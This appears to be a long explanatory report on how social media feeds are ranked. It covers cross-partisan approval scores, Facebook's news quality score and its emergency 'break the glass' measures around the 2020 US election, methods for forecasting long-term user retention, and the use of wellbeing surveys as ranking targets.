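| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan column | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Useful guide | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

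A formula that uses the lower figure puts the guide well ahead. X's Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch, applies a similar idea to the explanatory notes that users write about other people's posts. It looks for whatever division most separates people over a particular tweet, rather than assuming that the division is between left and right. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes with support across that division were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 also found that those with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with more helpful and respectful language.

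A score based on comments could count a quarrel as agreement, because both sides may comment on a post to fight each other. A score based on approval from both sides has other weaknesses. People who disagree about politics may share a false belief about medicine, and a party's supporters may never approve of an accurate report that embarrasses their party. Such a score also tends to favour bland posts that nobody objects to.

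*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested an approximation of this method on people's own X, Facebook and Reddit feeds, starting in October 2024. The software replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that had broader approval, and added more where those subjects made up less than 15% of the feed. The paper's title reports reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement, but the project tested several ranking methods, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of diverse approval.

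### When quality and engagement conflict

Many workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, especially for posts about politics or health and posts that spread through long chains of sharing. A 2019 analysis at Facebook, for instance, found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to get low scores on the company's own measure of quality.

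Cunningham and colleagues warn that the posts people see can exaggerate the conflict between quality and engagement. Suppose the two are unrelated, so that a quarter of candidate posts are high in both, a quarter are low in both, and the rest are high in only one. If a feed shows every post that is high in at least one, all of its low-quality posts will be highly engaging, but only half of its high-quality posts will be. Anyone who studied that feed would conclude that low quality attracts engagement, although the ranking created the pattern. Participants still thought the evidence was often sufficient to show a real conflict.

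The same problem affects a figure about Facebook's most-viewed posts and links. The Integrity Institute, where two of the paper's authors work, found that between 60% and 80% of those listed for 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied its content. There is no comparable figure for less popular posts, so this shows that the ranking let poor content reach huge audiences, but not that poor content did better than good content.

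### An experiment with very frequent posters

A platform can also judge posts by how their authors behave. In 2026 researchers from Northwestern University and the University of Chicago published a study in *Nature* that tested a feed that reduced the influence of people who post extremely often. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* explains that a small number of extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts.

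The team, led by William Brady, recruited 2,000 American users of Bluesky who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each person had one of three randomly assigned feeds:

- an engagement feed, modelled on those of the major platforms
- a chronological feed, which served as the control
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

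Participants answered weekly surveys, and the team analysed about 20 million posts. Nearly a quarter of Bluesky posts contained political language and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Northwestern's business school. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed consistently showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

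That enjoyment result is encouraging for quality scores, but neither article gives the size of the difference or reports that people preferred the diversified feed to the chronological one. The feeds had no significant effect on how participants posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, and two months may be too short to show whether people would stay.

The two university articles also disagree with each other. Northwestern's says the new feed acted on toxicity directly, so a fall in toxicity would be partly by design. Kellogg Insight says the algorithm only turned down overamplified accounts and made no judgement about content, which would make the fall more surprising. Kellogg Insight also puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, compared with nearly 80% in Northwestern's article, though the larger figure may include posts expressing outrage. The articles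 also give opposite accounts of how users of the engagement feed misjudged their networks. One says they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, while the other says they underestimated others' tolerance of such posts.

Frequent posting is an imperfect sign of low quality. During a hurricane, a weather service may post every few minutes, and a simple penalty for frequency would hide its posts when people most need them.

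### Facebook's news ecosystem quality score

Facebook's news ecosystem quality score, or NEQ, rates news publishers. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a *New York Times* report, described it as a secret ranking based on signals about the quality of a publisher's journalism. Little else about its inputs is public. *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (Brown and Levin, June 2020) set out the company's plans to favour original reporting, and Facebook also used openness about who wrote an article as a ranking signal. Outsiders don't know whether NEQ included either signal. The score normally played only a minor role in the feed.

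In the days after the US election of 3 November 2020, false claims about discarded and miscounted ballots spread widely on Facebook, and staff proposed giving NEQ more weight. Three unnamed people with knowledge of the decision told the *Times* that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed. Unnamed employees said the change made CNN, NPR and the *Times* itself sharply more visible, while Breitbart, on the right, and Occupy Democrats, on the left, became less visible. The *Times* gives no figures for these publishers.

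Outside data offer mixed support. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) examined more than a thousand sources and found a shift towards trustworthy ones. According to a footnote in that paper, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023) found no substantial change in views of five prominent outlets.

At a staff meeting the week after the election, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, according to two people who attended. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, responded publicly that Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. In December, the company confirmed in a *Times* report, also carried by Deccan Herald, that it had reversed the change that favoured authoritative outlets. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, described that change as a temporary step to limit inaccurate claims about the election.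 The accounts of Zuckerberg's part in the change and of its effects on named publishers come from unnamed sources.

### The break-glass measures

Raising the weight of NEQ was one of 63 temporary changes that Facebook called "break the glass" measures. Most of the public detail comes from a 122-page memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Very little of the committee's evidence on social media reached its final report, according to the radio programme Fresh Air, but the memo leaked. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, who was one of its authors, says that it describes 12 of the 63. These are the main ones, grouped by how they worked:

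| Basis | Measure | Started in 2020 | Ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher quality | Raise high-NEQ news and lower low-NEQ news in the feed | 7 November | Reduced from 1 December, ended 10 December; back from 13 January to 16 February |
| Publisher quality | Lower political videos from low-NEQ news pages | 12 October | No end recorded |
| Publisher quality | Stop suggesting low-NEQ pages for users to follow | 22 October | Ended 10 December; back after 6 January until 16 February |
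| Predicted rule-breaking | Lower posts in proportion to the predicted chance that they contain hate speech, graphic violence or incitement | 20–26 October | Ended 3 December; back after 6 January until 25 January |
| Keywords | Lower posts claiming voter fraud | 5 November | Ended 30 November; back in January for other false claims |
| Author's record | Lower posts from users who had repeatedly shared debunked claims | 5 November | Ended 3 December; back from 14 to 29 January |
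| Speed of spread | Limit fast-spreading links to new or unknown websites | 9 October | Ended 10 December |
| Groups | Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | No end recorded |
| Comments | Freeze comments in groups with high rates of hateful or violent ones | October | Ended 1 December; back after 6 January until 29 January |

The third type of demotion, based on predicted rule-breaking, let Facebook act on weak evidence without removing anything. If a classifier gave a post a 40% chance of breaking the rules, the post lost 40% of its distribution. If the same cut applied to the ranking score, the quarrelsome post from the earlier example would fall from 0.65 to 0.39 and still rank above the useful guide at 0.35. With a 50% chance, it would fall to 0.325, below the guide. According to Jackson, internal messages suggested that this worked well, but catching most of the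 harmful posts meant acting on predictions that were often wrong, so innocent posts lost some of their audience too.

In December, Facebook (2020) said that it had further demoted posts its systems predicted to be misinformation, limited live videos that might concern the election, and shown people a message before they shared posts with an election label. It didn't list all 63 measures, and the public still has no complete account of what they did or when.

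### Why Facebook lifted them

Rosen (2021) gave Meta's explanation in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. He wrote that sudden surges of activity could overwhelm the company's normal enforcement, so it prepared extra measures and turned some of them off gradually as warning signs such as user reports returned to earlier levels. Many stayed in place until the inauguration on 20 January.

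The leaked record partly supports him. Facebook's incitement metrics had returned to pre-election levels by early December, and the company weakened the NEQ change in steps. It set 8 December as a target date and lifted at least 34 of the 63 measures, so many others may have stayed on. But the NEQ change ended nearly six weeks before the inauguration, while the defeated president's supporters were still contesting the result. Facebook also turned down a senator's request to keep its protections for Georgia's runoff elections on 5 January, saying they were meant for national events.

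Some critics think Facebook's real reason for revoking the safeguards was growth. Bagchi and colleagues cite Facebook employees who claimed this. Jackson reports that the company dropped some restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they reduced group growth a lot relative to the harm they prevented.

Former committee investigators, writing in Just Security, give more weight to politics. They found little direct evidence that profit motivated the companies' handling of the 2020 election, and say that staff who wanted bold action were more likely to meet political objections than explicitly financial ones. Facebook has denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on a political party. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, argue that internal documents contradict this denial.

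One disputed case was a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rules but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook used it on groups but not on publishers' pages. Two unnamed people told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had objected because it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied that politics was the reason. He said the score could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that opponents could get a page demoted by filling it with toxic comments. That is a real weakness in the score, whatever the company's motive was.

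### The "bad for the world" test

The clearest evidence that Facebook weighed quality against use comes from another experiment reported in November 2020. The company had surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts seen by very many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world", and an internal analysis found the pattern was strongest in the top 1% or 2% by reach.

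Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower in the feed. The prediction is based on surveys, but it can serve as a quality score if the platform applies the same one to every viewer. It can also wrongly lower an accurate report of a bad event, such as an earthquake, because users may call the report bad for the world when they mean the event.

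The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary, which the *Times* reviewed, said the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

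A weaker penalty on more posts can leave the worst posts with more views than a stronger penalty on those posts alone. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 300 posts would each get 1,000 views. Halving the reach of the worst 100 removes 50,000 views, all from those posts. Cutting the reach of all 300 by 10% removes 30,000 views, but only 10,000 from the worst 100.

Osborne said that Facebook never changed its feed solely because of the effect on time spent. This is compatible with the internal summary, which says only that the lost visits led the team to try something else. The report doesn't give the size of the loss, so readers can't tell how much quality Facebook gave up for each visit it kept. They also can't tell how much the NEQ change would have reduced visits, because NEQ scored publishers and this model scored individual posts.

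### What can be said about 6 January

On 6 January 2021 supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying his defeat. The records show that several measures, including the NEQ change, were off that day and Facebook restored them within about a week. It evidently thought they would help in the new emergency.

It is unclear whether the measures would have prevented any of the violence, because no experiment compared similar groups of people with and without them during those weeks. According to Jackson, the memo singled out Facebook groups as a driver of "Stop the Steal", the movement to overturn the result. A score for news publishers has little effect on what people organise inside a group. The more relevant measure, a ban on recommending new groups, remained in force.

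Research on attitudes doesn't settle the matter either. In the 2020 election experiment by Guess and colleagues, which ended on 23 December, the chronological feed had no significant effect on attitudes. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* that exposure to such sources was concentrated and had no effects on attitudes. These results count against the idea that the feed radicalised the average user. They are much weaker evidence about the small number of people who planned or joined the attack, because an effect on a few thousand people could disappear in an average.

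Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one set of measures, and said that responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them. They can be legally and morally responsible even if a different feed would have made the attack smaller, and the evidence doesn't show whether it would have.

### The dispute over untrustworthy news

The emergency measures also affected research. In the 2020 election experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This is the same gap as the 70% increase described earlier, which used the algorithmic feed as the baseline. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had changed the algorithmic feed during the experiment and that the published study hadn't reported the 63 measures. Readers might therefore credit Facebook's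 ordinary algorithm with an effect that was partly temporary.

They used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of news links that people had shared at least 100 times. The share of those views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in the period from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so just over half of it fell within that period.

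Without the measures, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown roughly 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This rough estimate assumes that the measures cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24% while they were active. If the share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was 59. Without the measures, it would have been 78 if they were active throughout the experiment, or about 68 if they were active only from 3 November.

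The calculation assumes that the measures caused the whole drop and didn't affect the chronological feed, and neither is certain. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of websites, while Guess and colleagues say they counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. False claims may also have surged after the election, in which case the measures did more than the 24% suggests. NEQ can't explain the whole shift, because its extra weight was switched off for more than a month in the middle of it.

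The researchers behind the original study stood by their methods and results, according to Jackson, and said they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That warning was fair, but it didn't mention that the system had changed during the study. The disagreement is therefore more about how far the results apply to normal times than about whether the researchers measured that period correctly.

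Bagchi and colleagues warn more generally that a company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its feed, because platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms the way researchers publish their plans before an experiment. They don't show that Facebook did this. The 24% fall supports the claim that ranking changes can reduce people's exposure to untrustworthy information, but not Jackson's stronger claim that the measures prove Meta could solve the problem if it ranked for news quality.

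### Publisher scores since 2020

Facebook restored the extra weight on NEQ for about five weeks after the Capitol attack, then removed it but kept other signals of news quality. From 12 January 2021, it gave more distribution to articles with more original reporting and less to those with no new reporting or analysis. In December 2021, it stopped using transparent authorship as a signal because it hadn't significantly affected the news ecosystem, but said it would keep promoting quality news through more effective signals. Its public guidelines still listed the click-gap demotion in November 2024.

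News became less prominent over the same period. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes the decline to the company's ranking changes. With fewer news stories in the feed, even a heavily weighted publisher score would affect fewer posts.

The evidence shows that Meta kept some publisher-level quality signals until at least late 2024, but no public source appears to settle whether Facebook was still using NEQ in 2026. The March 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* explains that choosing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily changes the ranking score of a post and others like it. Those controls don't show users how Facebook rates publishers.

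## Ranking for long-term value

When the cyclist opens the app, it has milliseconds to rank the brake guide against a celebrity video. The launch test for its ranking formula lasts a week or two, but it takes months to learn whether she still uses the app and is glad that she does. "Long-term value" can mean value to the platform, which companies usually measure by retention, or value to the user, which nobody measures directly. Most published methods optimize for retention.

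Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about the delay before a change shows its full effect. Typical tests last between three days and three months. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so they can't wait half a year for each result. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect grows along a smooth exponential curve, only about 15% of it appears after one week and 28% after two. Detecting an effect at 28% of its full size takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect, so a useful change can easily look worthless in a launch test.

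### Early results that reversed

Some effects also change direction. The first three cases below come from Cunningham and colleagues and the last from Sigerson and colleagues:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to a ranking based on clicks in 2012 | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | By three months it had recovered and passed the holdout group's |
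| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group of users | Most measures of activity were up after a month, including about 0.4% more views | Overall activity was down after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year it was higher than in the control group |

An experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggests how this can happen. Microsoft deliberately gave some people worse results. Those people put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Clickbait may work the same way on a feed. In Facebook's test, the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show ads) mattered most.

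These cases are thinly documented. The YouTube demotion figures come from an executive quoted in a business book, and Facebook's two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Neither result has a published margin of error.

Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought reversals were rare and that the public literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction. But participants named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, so early results are least reliable for some of the changes a platform would make to move away from engagement. Companies also tend to stop tests that start badly, so they rarely find out whether the results would have reversed.

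### Waiting for the result

A platform can avoid forecasting by using a holdout. It keeps, say, a random 1% of users on the old ranking for several months, then compares the share of each group that still uses the app.

The comparison has to include people who have left. Suppose 900 people spend 30 minutes a day on the app and 100 spend 10, for an average of 28 minutes. If a new ranking drives away the 100 light users and changes nothing else, the average among those who remain rises to 30. A platform that looked only at current users would count this as a success.

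At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. Long tests are hard to sustain because engineers have to maintain two systems and the holdout group misses any improvements. The results also get harder to interpret, because teams often keep adding features to the new version, and after a year the comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few can show whether a company's forecasts are any good.

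### Forecasting from early behaviour

The simplest forecast uses the early effect on the outcome itself. If daily users rise by 0.1% in two weeks, the platform assumes they will stay 0.1% higher, or multiplies that increase by a factor learned from older tests. Workshop participants said this method was often hard to improve on.

A surrogate index combines several early measures:

1. The platform looks at past users and records their early behaviour (S), background details such as their country (X), and how much they used the app six months later (Y).
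2. It trains a model to predict Y from S and X. The prediction is the index, written E[Y | S, X].
3. It runs a two-week A/B test and calculates the index for everyone in both groups.
4. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose the model predicts days of use in the sixth month as 2 + (3 × current days of use per week) + (0.5 × current posts saved per week). A new ranking raises days of use by 0.1 per week and lowers saves by 0.2 per week. The forecast effect is (3 × 0.1) − (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.2 more days of use in the sixth month.

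*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method, which Athey and colleagues proposed. The first is that the two groups in the test are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second is that S and X predict Y in the same way in the old data and the new test. The third and most demanding, called surrogacy, is that once the platform knows S and X, knowing which ranking a person received does not improve its prediction of Y. Under this assumption, the ranking affects later use only through the early behaviour that the platform recorded.

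Clickbait can break this assumption. Two people may click equally often in the first two weeks, one on useful guides and the other on headlines that disappoint. The index predicts the same future for both, although the second is already losing trust in the app. A permanent ranking change also breaks the assumption because it keeps affecting people after the two weeks end.

The index can also reflect correlation rather than causation. People with plenty of free time click more this week and use the app more next year, so a model trained on past users may overstate how much the clicks themselves increase later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can make the index overestimate long-term effects. At worst it produces a "surrogate paradox", where engagement rises and the index predicts a gain, but retention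 falls. In a 21-month test of advertising on Pandora, a music service, methods based on ordinary usage data often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction wrong.

Forecasts can still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared simple 14-day forecasts at Netflix, built from early values of the outcome itself, with effects measured on day 63. The two supported the same conclusion about 95% of the time. That rate overstates how useful the forecasts are, because agreement is easy if many changes have no clear effect. For the changes that had clearly succeeded by day 63, the paper reports recall of 79% and 65%, so the forecasts would have missed at least a fifth of them.

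*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a longer period. After the first month, its index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. That is encouraging, but revenue is easier to observe than a reader's gradual loss of trust.

Platforms can reduce the free-time problem by training the forecast on past experiments, comparing early and late effects across many A/B tests. Chance can still create a false pattern, because a group that happens to contain more keen users will have high early and late figures even if both groups saw identical feeds. One remedy is to split each test's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. This approach requires many long experiments, which few companies have.

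### Crediting posts for later visits

Reinforcement learning builds delayed outcomes into the ranking itself. The system takes account of the user's current situation, shows her some posts, and later receives a reward, such as one point for each day she returns. It learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each choice:

value = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₁ is tomorrow's reward, r₂ is the next day's, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. After each step, the system compares its earlier estimate with the reward it received plus its new estimate of the rewards that will follow. If the cyclist returns on Friday because of a post she saw on Monday, repeated updates gradually raise the estimated value of showing her that post.

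Suppose a celebrity video brings her back tomorrow, while the brake guide brings her back on days three, five and seven. With γ at 0.9, the video is worth 0.9 and the guide about 1.8, but with γ at 0.5, the video is worth 0.5 and the guide only 0.16. Either post can therefore rank higher, depending on how much weight the company gives to later visits.

It is hard to tell which posts led a user to stay on a platform. Someone who watches 200 videos a day has seen 6,000 after a month, and each has probably changed her chance of staying by very little. Some systems therefore optimize for rewards that arrive sooner. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a reinforcement learning test on 40 million users of a video platform, in which the number of videos watched rose by 8.85%. The system was designed to increase value within a single session, so the result doesn't show that people came back more often.

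### Recent tests on live platforms

Kuaishou and Pinterest have tested several methods aimed at longer-term outcomes. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to favour lasting relationships between viewers and creators. *SWIM* (2026) describes another Kuaishou system, which generates about 70 possible lists from 60 candidate videos and picks the list that is best as a whole. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest predicts whether people will return to posts they save.

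| Test | Size and length | Time spent | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, viewer–creator relationships | 20% of users, November to December 2024 | Daily app use +0.083% | Weekly retention +0.021% |
| Kuaishou, whole lists | 5% of traffic, seven days | App time +0.351% | Seven-day retention +0.048% |
| Pinterest, saved posts | About 12 million users per group, 29 April to 26 June 2025 | Total time +0.39% | Number of users spending time on the app +0.01% |

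The paper on viewers and creators claims that a 0.02% gain in retention means "millions of additional active users". *SWIM* puts Kuaishou's daily users at more than 400 million, and 0.021% of 400 million is 84,000, far fewer than the millions claimed.

The retention gain in the whole-list test has a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 0.09%. The test ran for only seven days, so it can't show whether the gain will last. Pinterest's test was much longer, but its gain in total time came almost entirely from people who would have used the app anyway. The paper doesn't mark the 0.01% rise in users as statistically significant.

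Pinterest has also tried giving a recommendation credit for what people do after seeing it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes tests on 1.5% of home feed traffic over three to four weeks and reports significant improvements in engagement. These papers come from the companies, and their main results concern behaviour rather than whether users felt better off.

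### Using return visits to infer value

A return visit might also help reveal what a user values. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the two decision-makers in Kleinberg's model, impulsive system 1 and deliberate system 2. They assume that a session which satisfies an impulse makes people more likely to return only briefly, while a worthwhile session has a longer effect. They model visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events:

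visit rate = μ + sum over past sessions of [a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)]

The base rate is μ, and t is the time since each session. A session triggers an average of a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through deliberate choice. Both numbers depend on how well the session's posts match the user's impulsive and deliberate tastes. The effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, and the model assumes the impulsive one fades faster.

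In this invented example, celebrity videos have an a₁ of 0.4 and an a₂ of 0.1, while the brake guide has the reverse. The decay rates are 4 and 1 per day:

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, celebrity videos | Extra visits per day, brake guide |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total extra visits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both sessions lead to the same number of extra visits, but the platform can tell them apart by when those visits happen. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the platform can learn both sets of tastes if the decay rates differ and the user has seen a sufficiently varied mix of posts. It can then rank posts by her deliberate tastes alone.

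The proof also requires that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real feeds break this condition whenever they respond to recent behaviour. The paper tests the method only on visits simulated with its own model. One simulation used about a million sessions for a single imaginary user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many, although the paper suggests pooling data from similar users.

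A more basic problem is that the data can show that one effect fades slowly, but the link between that effect and value is only an assumption of the model. Habits also fade slowly. In the Phone Dashboard experiment, people were still using their apps less several weeks after the payments ended. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, so their method could misclassify a habit as a deliberate choice.

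*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models people as visiting more often when recommendations are good enough, but losing interest with extended use. A platform might therefore gain more visits over time by encouraging people to take breaks. The goal is still engagement, although users might also welcome the breaks.

### Why proxies drift

A proxy can stop working once a platform starts to optimise it. Workshop participants gave the example of a team that notices people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. The team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day seven, but this no longer predicts activity on day 60, because many of them came for the notification rather than because they liked the app.

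Creators can also weaken a proxy by gaming it. WNYC Studios reported that when YouTube rewarded clicks, performers known as "Reply Girls" gamed its recommendations with irrelevant videos. An executive told Businessworld that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear after YouTube switched to watch time. But watch time had weaknesses too, and by 2019 YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time", according to Fortune (2019).

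A forecast can also become outdated without anyone gaming it. An index trained on notification experiments may fail on later ones and may be badly wrong about a ranking change. A platform therefore has to keep running some long tests to check whether its proxies still predict the outcomes it cares about.

### Retention and benefit to the user

Even a perfect forecast of retention would measure value to the platform, not directly to users. It would usually be some evidence of value to users as well, since people have a reason to leave an app that keeps wasting their time. But people also return out of habit, because they have nothing better to do, or because their friends are there.

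Newport's *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* summarises an experiment that shows how retention can differ from long-term value. Deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day and led to small but significant improvements in happiness and life satisfaction. Afterwards, participants planned to use Facebook much less. Their daily visits before the experiment would have counted as good retention.

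The value of a visit also depends on what the person would have done instead. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every option an "enrichment", meaning its real value to the user, and a "temptation", meaning its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted combination of the two. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7:

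| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the platform | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Comedy on the platform | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Gossip elsewhere | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.8 |

If the alternative is gossip, the platform should recommend the comedy, because the user would ignore the more enriching documentary and read the gossip. If the alternative is studying, the comedy tempts her away from an activity worth 9 to one worth only 5. A platform that counts visits would credit the comedy equally in both cases. Anwar and colleagues say that their model suits services such as Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds where posts appear without being chosen.

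People can stay on an app because their friends use it, even if they would all prefer another one. Suppose every member of a cycling club dislikes the app where the club arranges its rides, but each keeps using it because the others do. An A/B test that changes one member's feed might show no effect on retention, no matter how much worse the feed became.

Ranking for retention can also promote posts that a platform has other reasons to limit. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote both workshop papers, distinguishes low-quality posts, such as clickbait, from "sensitive" ones, such as nudity, abuse and highly partisan politics. He writes that demoting low-quality posts often helps retention, but demoting sensitive ones often hurts it. Some users want sensitive posts, so the drop in retention may reflect a real loss to them. But retention doesn't measure the harm to someone abused in a popular post unless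 that person leaves the platform.

A fall in retention is therefore usually stronger evidence of a problem than a rise is of success, because the people who left did so despite their habits and their friends there. But some may have left satisfied, like the cyclist, who might stop visiting because her brakes now work.

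## Wellbeing as a ranking target

A platform that wants to know whether its feed leaves people better off can ask them in a user-level survey. But "wellbeing" covers several things, and a ranking change is more likely to affect some than others:

| Measure | Example of what a survey asks | Plausible effect of a ranking change |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Whether reading the feed today made the user angry, sad or disgusted | Noticeable, but may fade quickly |
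| Satisfaction with the app | How the user rates today's experience on YouTube | Usually small |
| Bad experiences | Whether the user was bullied on the app in the past week | Sometimes large, if the ranking can target the cause |
| General wellbeing and life satisfaction | How often the user felt cheerful or woke up rested in the past two weeks | Very small, since health, work and family matter far more |

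The workshop participants' experience broadly fits this pattern. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". It said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to improve general wellbeing. Meta's regular TRIPS survey asked Facebook and Instagram users about bad experiences in the past seven days, including bullying, nudity and misinformation. In 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made reported bullying less severe but no less common.

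Such surveys can catch harm that software misses, because whether a message is harassment may depend on who sent it. But if a platform demotes nudity and people then report seeing less of it, the survey shows that the demotion worked without showing that people feel better.

### How many people a survey needs

To compare two versions of a feed, a platform needs roughly this many answers from each group:

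n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The last column assumes that 2% of people answer:

| Effect (SD) | Answers needed per group | People to ask, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
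| 0.02 | 39,000 | 3.9 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 15.7 million |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, so only the largest platforms can hope to detect most of these effects. On a ten-point life satisfaction question with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is equivalent to one person in 25 answering one point higher.

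Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces the number of people the platform needs, because each person's first answer accounts for some of the variation in the second. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the platform needs only about half as many people, although it has to persuade them to answer twice.

### Target, launch test or limit

Ranking directly for wellbeing is the hardest option. The value model needs a prediction for each post, but a survey about the past two weeks covers thousands of posts. A platform could train a model to predict how people later feel from what they saw, but like the retention forecasts in the previous section, its predictions could reflect correlation rather than causation. For example, lonely people may watch more late-night comedy without the comedy making them lonely. Cunningham and colleagues found little public information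 on using user-level surveys to steer a feed towards wellbeing.

A platform can instead rank by an action that seems to show that people have thought about a post and found it beneficial. Pinterest did this in the tests described earlier by favouring posts that people were likely to save and return to. Workshop participants generally found that such deliberate actions did more for retention than casual ones, but that doesn't show that people who save more posts feel better.

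Platforms can also use wellbeing measures to decide whether to launch a change. Two platforms at the workshop used satisfaction surveys to judge new features or long-term progress, but most ranking changes had effects too small to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

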